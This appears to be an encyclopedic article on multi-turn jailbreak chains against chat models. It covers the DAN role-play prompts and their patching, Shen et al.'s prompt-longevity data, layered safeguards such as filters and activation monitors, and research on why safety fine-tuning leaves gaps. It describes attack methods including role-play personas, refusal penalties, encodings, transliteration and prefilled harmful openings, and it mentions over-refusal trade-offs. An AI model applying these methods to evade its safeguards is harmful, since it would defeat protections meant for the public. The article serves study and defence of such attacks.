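# Jailbreak prompt chains in chat models and how they are patched

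## What a jailbreak chain is and which safeguards it meets

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The term comes from phones and games consoles, where it means removing the manufacturer's limits, and users applied it to chat models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A jailbreak chain spreads the jailbreak over several messages, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Each message may look acceptable alone, which makes a chain harder to catch with safeguards that judge one message at a time.

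A patch is any change a developer makes to a deployed assistant to stop a known jailbreak, whether by retraining the model, filtering its traffic or acting against accounts. Two leading developers do not expect patching to end the problem. Anthropic judged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully immune to jailbreaks. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, OpenAI says it expects some broadly reusable jailbreaks to exist for any system built on deep learning and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

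### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model does not remember a conversation in the way a person does. At every turn the software around it passes in the new message together with what both sides have said so far, and the model generates its reply from all of that text. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks that run over many turns, write this as

r_t ~ V(q_t, H_{t-1})

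Here q_t is the user's message at turn t, H_{t-1} is the history up to the previous turn, V is the model and r_t is its reply. The tilde means that the model samples its reply from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a message on one try and answer the same message, with the same history, on the next. The software then adds the new pair to the history, giving H_t = H_{t-1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}. The starting history, H_0, contains the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation), if there is one.

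A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation. At the third turn, the model works from the system prompt, the user's three messages and its own first two replies. The user wrote only part of that text but influenced most of it, because the model's replies were responses to the user.

A single-prompt jailbreak relies on one message, while a chain also uses the earlier messages and replies in the conversation. Li and colleagues count a forbidden request sent fifty times in different wording as fifty single attempts, not a chain. The distinction is less clear when each rewording responds to the last refusal. They count that case as a multi-turn attack because the later messages depend on the earlier replies.

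Ordinary conversations also narrow gradually, as people ask a general question, read the answer and ask something more specific. A safeguard that treated every such conversation as an attack would block much legitimate use. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can. A safeguard's ability to distinguish attacks from ordinary use therefore depends heavily on its observation scope, which is whether it covers a turn, a session or several sessions at once.

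### What counts as a jailbreak, and how broad it is

Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. Security researchers commonly distinguish the two by whether the attack comes from the user, as in a jailbreak, or from a third party, as in prompt injection. The third party's hostile text might be in a web page or email that the assistant opens for the user, who may be the victim. Usage varies, though. OpenAI calls an attack "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the hostile content comes from a third party.

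Altering an open model's weights, the numbers that training sets, is a different kind of attack. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away or cut them out. In 2026 researchers did this to models from Meta and Google in minutes, on consumer hardware. The attack needs no carefully worded prompt, and the developer's filters and account rules do not apply to a copy on someone else's machine. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is running, therefore rates output filtering as deployable today against hostile users but inadequate against capable adversaries who fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues exclude attacks on the model itself from their definition and assume an attacker who works through the conversation interface.

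Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain, while a narrow one unlocks little beyond a specific behaviour. Developers define this boundary slightly differently. Anthropic has described the most worrying techniques as those that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain, while OpenAI stresses that the method works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. In 2026 Anthropic added a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a filter but unlocks only requests that the company blocks as a precaution and considers very unlikely to be harmful. A jailbreak's breadth does not depend on how many prompts it uses.

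The emphasis on universality assumes that attackers need many answers. Anthropic expects the threat actors it plans against to require dozens of queries over weeks or months. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about one reply slipping past one layer, because it hypothesises that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. The argument is plausible for laboratory work but weaker for computer security, where a single output can be valuable. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it yields, for example, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

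### Safety fine-tuning in outline

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but no settled tendency to refuse requests. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse or limit harmful help.

In outline, the developer first trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with the refusals or partial answers it should imitate. The model then produces several replies to a request, and human raters or another AI model judge which are better. The developer commonly trains a separate reward model on these judgments to score replies nobody has rated. Reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a written constitution,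 and mentions crowd workers who help through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Earlier models were trained to make something close to a yes-or-no decision about the request. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, training that judges the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's reason was that many questions in biology or computer security are dual-use, with a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. The change is also somewhat relevant to chains. A chain can disguise what the user wants, but a reply must eventually contain the harmful detail, unless the user collects it in individually harmless pieces.

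Stricter training also increases over-refusal, which is refusing or blocking a harmless request. OpenAI reported that, in biology, the score for safe replies to the most severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while the score for not over-refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The gain outweighs the loss on these tests, but benign requests far outnumber severe ones in real traffic, so even a small drop affects many people.

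### The layers, in the order a message meets them

Safety fine-tuning is only one of the safeguards around a deployed assistant. Account rules also determine what a user may ask for before a message reaches the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI runs similar programmes. When it tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a software flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary access and 92% under the access level for vetted defenders. OpenAI also applies a more cautious refusal boundary to accounts that look risky.

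An input filter then checks the message. The filter is usually a classifier, which scores text as harmful or harmless and may be a separate model or a small add-on to the main one. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on biological, chemical and cyber topics, and a slower reasoning model to examine the ones it flags. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of developers' defences, recommends that filters take the conversation history into account, because harmful intent may be spread over several turns. It also warns that indirect phrasing often gets past filters that work on text alone, and advises against relying on them as the only defence.

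How much filtering a message goes through depends partly on the product. *Beyond Training* found that four vendors handle filtering differently: Amazon sells it as a configurable layer, Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that they can call before or after the model, and Google lets customers set a threshold for each category of harm. Two apps built on the same model may therefore respond differently to the same chain.

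The message next joins the conversation history after the system prompt, which often includes safety instructions. Anthropic found that the instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one stream of text, so it has to be trained to give the system prompt priority. In OpenAI's automated tests of users trying to override system prompt instructions, Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time.

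Then the trained model generates a reply, and its safety fine-tuning either makes it refuse or fails to. Developers often test this layer with the filters switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat GPT models, so neither figure describes normal traffic. Astra still failed to refuse about one prompt in twelve, which the other layers would have had to stop.

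An output filter checks the reply before or while the user receives it. Some filters score the reply alone, and others, called exchange classifiers, score it together with the input. A newer type monitors the model's internal activations, the numerical values it computes while generating text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the reply, runs a separate check, and then blocks the reply or lets it continue. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes these monitors as harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, if developers calibrate and validate them.

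The last safeguard is a review of the logs, which happens after the user already has the answer. Slower and more powerful classifiers, and sometimes human investigators, search stored conversations for jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This requires keeping the conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gave the study and mitigation of jailbreaks as the reason for holding Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy the company admitted hurt it with customers. Under the account rules, OpenAI may respond to what reviewers find by adding monitoring, tightening blocking, restricting certain capabilities or banning the account.

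Several imperfect layers make a strong defence only if they tend to fail on different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same attacks fool every layer, one in ten does. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Layers also become less effective over time, so they need maintenance, which includes patching. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists maintenance safeguards alongside those that control access and those that restrain the system, and recommends that developers reassess their defences regularly as new jailbreaks appear.

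### Who attempts jailbreaks, and what developers fear

Hobbyists try jailbreaks out of curiosity, for sport, or because they want text the model declines to write. Academic and industrial researchers look for weaknesses to publish or report. Criminals want the output itself. Authorised testers try to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming.

Red-teamers often have advantages that outsiders lack. The four private firms that tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI could see which stage had blocked an attempt, and OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. Much of this work is now automated. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing time for the model under attack. Outsiders contribute too, and Anthropic takes submissions from security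 researchers through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The danger a technique poses depends partly on what its finder does with it. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique already in public circulation gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

Developers concentrate their strictest safeguards on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. In 2024, the AI Security Institute put these areas first in its misuse testing because the harms could be particularly large. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, though it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For Astra, OpenAI planned against a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial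 control systems and a major intrusion into international finance.

Much of what users call jailbreaking falls outside this concern. For example, users often try to get Claude to reveal its system prompt, but Anthropic publishes those prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them.

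## Role-play prompts and the first patches, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, partly to collect feedback from the public. Its staff and some outside groups had already tried to break the model. Employees interviewed for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) said these tests produced unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that the older GPT-3.5 also produced, so the company judged the risk acceptable. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that small changes in phrasing could change its answer, giving the example of a factual question it could answer in one wording but not in another. Users soon found that rewording a request could also get past a refusal.

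### DAN and its rewordings

In December 2022 a 22-year-old student, who gave his name only as Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character free of OpenAI's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), ChatGPT in this role gave an opinion of Hitler, named a culprit for the Kennedy assassination and answered other questions it would normally refuse. Walker told Business Insider that he wanted a neutral character, unlike the "evil" ones other users were making, and that OpenAI also seemed to restrict content that probably did not need it.

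The original DAN prompt was a single message, so it was not strictly a jailbreak chain. The character could persist through the session because the opening message stayed in the history that ChatGPT received at every turn. Users also sent reminders when the model dropped the role. These sessions were an early, crude form of chain because each reminder depended on the model's previous reply.

Within days of the post, some users reported that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT refused certain questions even when playing the role, and reminders no longer helped. Reddit users changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, which added an invented penalty for refusing, appeared on 4 February 2023. Users posted two more variants on 7 February, and Vice reported that OpenAI seemed to have added further filters by then. In April, Fortune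 (2023) described a small but growing community of jailbreakers that included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

It is unclear how much of this was patching. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. It was updating ChatGPT's model weekly at the time, but replies also varied from one try to the next, so a user who saw DAN fail could not tell whether OpenAI had patched it. However, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that many of the problems found in the first weeks were jailbreaks, and that the company added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data.

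### The prompts people shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compiled the most systematic record of the period in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had attached, and found 1,405 among 15,140 prompts. Three people relabelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, so the labels seem reliable. The collection is incomplete, however. Its prompts from the largest ChatGPT forum start only in February 2023, and its earliest DAN-type prompt dates from 8 January, after Walker's post.

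Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. Most prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from the websites. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, so a developer that watched only public forums would have learned of it months late.

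To group the prompts, the researchers compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity score exceeded 0.5, then ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 clusters, which the paper calls "communities", though they contain similar texts, not people. Because the method compares spelling, it tracks copies and edits well but can separate two prompts that express the same idea in different words.

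About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger clusters lasted 208 days on average. One of these, made up of the original DAN prompt and its close variants, circulated for 276 days and then stopped in October 2023, possibly because of patching. In other large clusters, users claimed a special operating mode, declared the conversation exempt from the usual rules or placed the request in a fictional world.

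### How long the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues report that one very successful prompt had stayed online for over 240 days, which shows how long people could find it, not how long it worked. Their tests on successive versions of GPT-3.5 are better evidence of whether prompts kept working. They had OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, generate 30 questions for each of 13 areas that the company's usage policy restricted, and checked the questions by hand. They then asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each large cluster, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question, and failed if it refused or only described the topic. They also tested a sample of prompts from the smaller clusters.

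| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Questions asked plainly | With prompts from the 11 large clusters | With prompts from smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The averages understate the prompts' effect in the more serious areas. The 13 areas included political lobbying, where the March version answered 97% of the questions without a jailbreak. For illegal activity, the prompts raised the share of questions answered from 5% to 52%.

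Success rates barely changed between March and June, although users had been reporting since December that prompts had stopped working. Particular wordings may well have failed on the ChatGPT website, which had its own filters, but the same families of prompts still worked on the underlying model in mid-June. By November most of them had failed. The model answered forbidden questions sent with a well-known jailbreak about 10% of the time, far less often than the same questions asked plainly. The researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the model refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves. The patch worked against known jailbreak prompts, but the model was still as likely as before to answer forbidden questions asked plainly.

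### What a patch could be

OpenAI usually did not explain how it fixed particular jailbreaks, so outsiders could seldom tell which kind of patch it had used. The slowest kind was retraining. OpenAI used adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and developers add the successful attacks to the training data, hoping the model will learn to ignore them. This does not teach the model an explicit rule. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company could not predict every input, so it relied on the model to generalise from rated examples. Training on DAN prompts could therefore help against similar prompts that nobody had written yet, but OpenAI could not know in advance how widely it would help. Science News Explores' *'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots* notes that the method also needs many examples of safe prompts.

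GPT-4, released in March 2023, shows how much retraining could achieve at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement describes an extra reward signal, supplied by GPT-4 itself acting as a classifier, that trained the model to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure covers all such requests, so it does not measure how much harder jailbreaking had become. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed and said that developers also needed to monitor for abuse.

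Changing the system prompt is much quicker than retraining the model, and the change applies to every new conversation. A general instruction can also cover requests that its author never imagined. But users write role-play prompts to persuade the model to follow their text instead, and OpenAI admitted that GPT-4 did not keep perfectly to the limits set in system messages. A public example had come in February 2023, when a start-up founder named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's newly announced Bing chatbot to reveal all its instructions, including one to keep them confidential.

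Filters were the remaining option. A keyword filter looks for particular words or phrases, so it can stop a copied prompt with very little computation. It fails as soon as someone replaces the words, and it also blocks people who are only discussing the jailbreak. A moderation classifier generalises better because it can recognise a harmful reply whatever prompt produced it, but only if the reply resembles the kinds of harm in its training data. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5's replies through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which looked for categories such as violence, sexual content and hate. A polite reply with practical advice on fraud may contain nothing that looks violent or hateful. The classifier cut the average attack success rate from 68.5% to 59.4%, and two filters from other organisations cut it by three points or less. Against the single most successful prompt, OpenAI's classifier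 cut the rate by 43 points. The researchers suspected that limited training data explained the weak average result.

### Paraphrases and over-refusal

People can word a role-play instruction in almost endless ways, so a fix aimed at one wording blocks that text and perhaps its near copies, but not the same idea in other words. Shen and colleagues found that reworded versions of the prompts blocked in November 2023 often got through again. *Rapid Response* (2024) later tested a partial solution, generating many variants of a few observed jailbreaks and training the defence on all of them. Researchers also traced the problem to a deeper conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests.

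A developer could instead target the idea behind the prompts, for instance by making the model refuse to play any character who lacks the model's usual limits. This would catch many paraphrases, but it would also stop people from writing villains or playing games. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, so a filter based on meaning would have had trouble separating them.

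OpenAI acknowledged over-refusal in ChatGPT's launch announcement, saying that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. On 15 December 2022, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT was now less likely to refuse, in release notes reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate*. Users began sharing DAN that same month. By February 2023, OpenAI was saying that ChatGPT refused some requests it shouldn't and failed to refuse some it should, and that it could improve on both.

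When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it applied the safety reward to both allowed and disallowed requests, so that the model could lose reward for an unnecessary refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the model as stricter with requests that broke the content policy and more open to those it could safely fulfil. One aim was to discourage users from disregarding the model's refusals.

### A bug or a lasting weakness

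In early 2023, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that targeted adversarial training could improve the situation a lot, though it was not clear that the problem would go away entirely. In a March 2023 interview, summarised in *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that people would have less need to jailbreak models as they gained more control over them, and noted that few people still jailbroke their iPhones. This is a reasonable answer to users like Walker, who thought the restrictions too broad, but not to people who want help with a serious crime, because developers will not offer that as a setting.

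Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, told Vice that safety measures added after the fact were inherently limited, because a model trained on toxic material would tend to leak it. He said companies could curate the training data instead, but that this was much more laborious and expensive. Liu thought many safeguards seemed "tacked-on" to systems that kept their hazardous capabilities. The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told Fortune (2023) in May that companies took a "scattershot" approach to choosing what to fix. She said people posted a finding, it went viral, and companies might fix it if it was bad enough or the finder was influential.

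OpenAI's own rules for outside researchers were closer to the critics' view. On 11 April 2023, the company began offering rewards for security flaws but excluded model safety issues, saying they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI's published programme rules list DAN among the exclusions and direct such reports to a separate form. The distinction makes sense because engineers can often trace an ordinary bug to faulty code and correct it, whereas DAN exploited behaviour that the model had learned from a very large number of examples. When OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it again excluded jailbreaks, although it runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk (OpenAI, 2026).

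Patches disabled most of the early role-play prompts, but the underlying weakness persisted, as expected. The UK AI Security Institute later found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems that OpenAI had built around its newer models.

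## Why safety fine-tuning leaves gaps

Developers patched the early jailbreaks one at a time, as if each were a separate fault. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that many of them shared two causes, both arising from the way developers train chat models. Their account is still the usual starting point, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it only a "prominent hypothesis". Wei and his colleagues could test GPT-4 and Claude only from the outside. Researchers have since measured what happens inside smaller open models, and their results support some parts of the account and revise others.

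### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can bring them into conflict, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. For example, a user can surround a harmful request with instructions that are harmless in themselves but leave little room for a refusal. Training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to follow them. Once the reply has opened cooperatively, pretraining also makes a refusal less likely, because people rarely write a willing opening and then decline. The DAN prompts, which give long instructions for playing a character, fit this description.

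The conflict is part of what the training optimises. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, learned by maximising roughly

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward is the reward model's score for a reply, and β and γ are fixed weights. The second term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and the third preserves its ability to predict ordinary text. Both terms are useful, but they make training give up some safety wherever safety conflicts with those goals.

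If this explanation is right, removing only the conflict from a prompt should make it lose its effect. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered one of the requests when they asked plainly, and Claude v1.3 answered none. Two kinds of conflicting instruction raised GPT-4's count to seven (22%) and eight (25%). When the researchers made the first instruction neutral and reversed the second, the counts fell to two (6%) and zero. These numbers are small, though, and the results for Claude support the explanation less strongly because only the second kind of instruction had any effect on it.

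### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining text covers far more languages, notations and formats than the examples used in safety fine-tuning. A model may therefore be able to follow a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

The idea predicts that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak, because it can understand harmful requests written in unusual forms that a weaker model cannot read. In a test using a standard computer encoding of text, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the harmful requests and answered 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered 34%, despite its more extensive safety training. The pattern does not hold for every kind of jailbreak, since role-play prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

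Mismatched generalisation also predicts that a patch will block attacks similar to its training examples but few others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play prompt in the study failed against it. Claude refused even a harmless request when it came with one of these prompts. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's other methods worked. The researchers then tried their three best methods on 317 requests they had not looked at beforehand. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figures measure how often refusals failed, not how useful the answers were. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from tests that combined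 techniques a model could resist separately.

Wei and colleagues argue from these two causes that scale alone will not close the gap. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. Greater scale may make mismatched generalisation worse, because the safety examples have to cover each new ability. They conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a weaker filter cannot flag an encoded request it cannot read.

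The argument that scale alone won't close these gaps is convincing, but broader safety training could still reduce them. In OpenAI's own tests, its newer models refuse far more jailbreak prompts than their predecessors did. Wei and colleagues thought that fully solving the problem of competing objectives might require developers to build human values into pretraining.

### Recognising harm without refusing

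Mismatched generalisation could mean that a model doesn't register that an unusual request is harmful, or that it registers this and still doesn't refuse. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which occurred.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did this for harmful requests in 23 languages, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On average the models refused 87.9% of the requests in languages with plenty of web text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. The researchers then used the first group of languages to compute a harmfulness direction:

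v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H and μ_N are the model's average activations, at one layer, for harmful and harmless prompts. A new prompt x with activations h(x) gets the score s(x) = h(x) · v. A high score means the activations resemble those for known harmful requests.

In most of the languages, including several where the models seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. If the models did not register harm in a language such as Khmer, harmful and harmless prompts in that language would get similar scores. Harmful prompts scored lower on average in the languages with little web text, and when the researchers added the direction to the activations, many of the refusals came back. These models therefore recognised harm fairly well across languages, but often too weakly to trigger a refusal.

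*HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. This may be one reason safety fine-tuning leaves gaps. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harmfulness signal is present.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the 2023 account. The study gave ten open models 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, then repeated the requests with altered spelling. The table gives the average share of each kind of reply.

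| Form of the request | Refused | On topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% | 5.5% |
| Hindi script | 92.5% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 8.7% | 57.5% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| English with digits for some letters | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% |

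Most of the refusals lost with the new spellings turned into off-topic text. If the only problem had been that safety training didn't cover those spellings, the lost refusals should have turned into harmful answers. A separate check found specific, usable harmful content in only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies.

The models could often work out what the requests meant. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the requests in Arabic written in Latin letters, yet it refused only 5% of them when it had to reply. Bin Safi had five models convert the text to its ordinary form before answering, which raised refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and spelling.

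The result shows that a drop in refusals is poor evidence of a successful jailbreak unless someone also reads the replies. It weakens the findings of *Jailbroken* less, because that paper counted off-topic replies separately and still found many on-topic answers from GPT-4. Model size may explain why the two studies differ. The largest model in Bin Safi's study, with 27 billion parameters, gave the most on-topic and the most harmful replies to Latin-letter Arabic. Larger models that read such text fluently may behave more as the 2023 account predicts.

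### The first few words of a reply

Another explanation is that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model generates its reply one token at a time.

The researchers compared versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. They chose these models because they considered their safety training the closest to that of leading proprietary models. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. At each position k in an answer, they gave both versions of the model the instruction x and the answer so far, y_<k, and compared their probabilities for the next token:

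D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same continuation as the model without safety training.

The probability of a complete harmful answer h shows why training can stop there:

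P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(h_>1 | x, h_1)

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its opening token multiplied by the probability of everything after it, given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the probability of the opening token, even if the probability of the rest stays close to one.

Starting a reply with a refusal is also enough to change the rest of it. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to between 2% and 16% when the researchers started its reply with a standard refusal phrase. The usual training methods do little to correct this shortcut. People who write example replies rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely produces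 a half-finished harmful answer that could lose reward.

If safety training is this shallow, a model should tend to continue a harmful answer that has already begun, and deeper training should reduce that tendency. The results matched both predictions. The safety-trained Llama-2 gave no harmful answers when asked plainly, but gave them in 42% to 57% of cases when researchers supplied the opening words.

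Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 "safety recovery" examples, each containing a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They varied how much harmful text came before the refusal, up to 100 tokens, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The rate fell to between 3% and 5%. An attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model became only slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

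Later work qualifies the finding in two ways. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that an internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues. The signal was clear only when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, and was much weaker in the reply's own tokens. A model with shallow safety training can therefore still carry information about the harm well into a reply. How far the effect of safety training extends also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as a standard method did, and that the effect lasted well beyond the reply's opening.

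Shallow training only partly explains why jailbreak chains work. It can explain why a harmful reply continues once it has started. But the model begins a new reply at every turn, with another chance to open with a refusal, and shallow training doesn't explain why it fails to do so late in a conversation.

### From single requests to conversations

One likely reason for these gaps is that safety examples built from single requests do not cover prompt chains. Their history before the request is empty or contains only a system prompt. Late in a chain, the new message may be short and refer back to earlier turns, so the harmful meaning may exist only in the combination. The number of possible histories grows with every turn, so even a very large collection of single requests provides little information about most of them.

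The model's own replies add to the difficulty because they are part of the conversation history. After five helpful answers on a subject, a sixth is a more natural continuation of the text than an abrupt refusal. Both causes that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 could therefore apply at once. The researchers did not test this; they turned the dialogues in Anthropic's red-teaming data into standalone prompts and left attacks over several rounds as an open question.

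If single-request training transfers poorly, defences that do well on single prompts should do worse in conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) reports success rates above 70% for human testers against defences with single-digit rates in automated single-turn tests. That comparison also replaced automated attackers with people, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. George Ingebretsen described a cleaner test, from a paper he wrote with Tom Gibbs and others, which presented the same attack either in one prompt or over several. Models that resisted one version did not necessarily resist the other, which suggests that conversations are a different problem for a model but not always a harder one.

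*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examines the internals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to explain why multi-turn jailbreaks work. It also examines a version of the model with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's activations when its output becomes harmful. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated multi-turn attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 64% on the original model.

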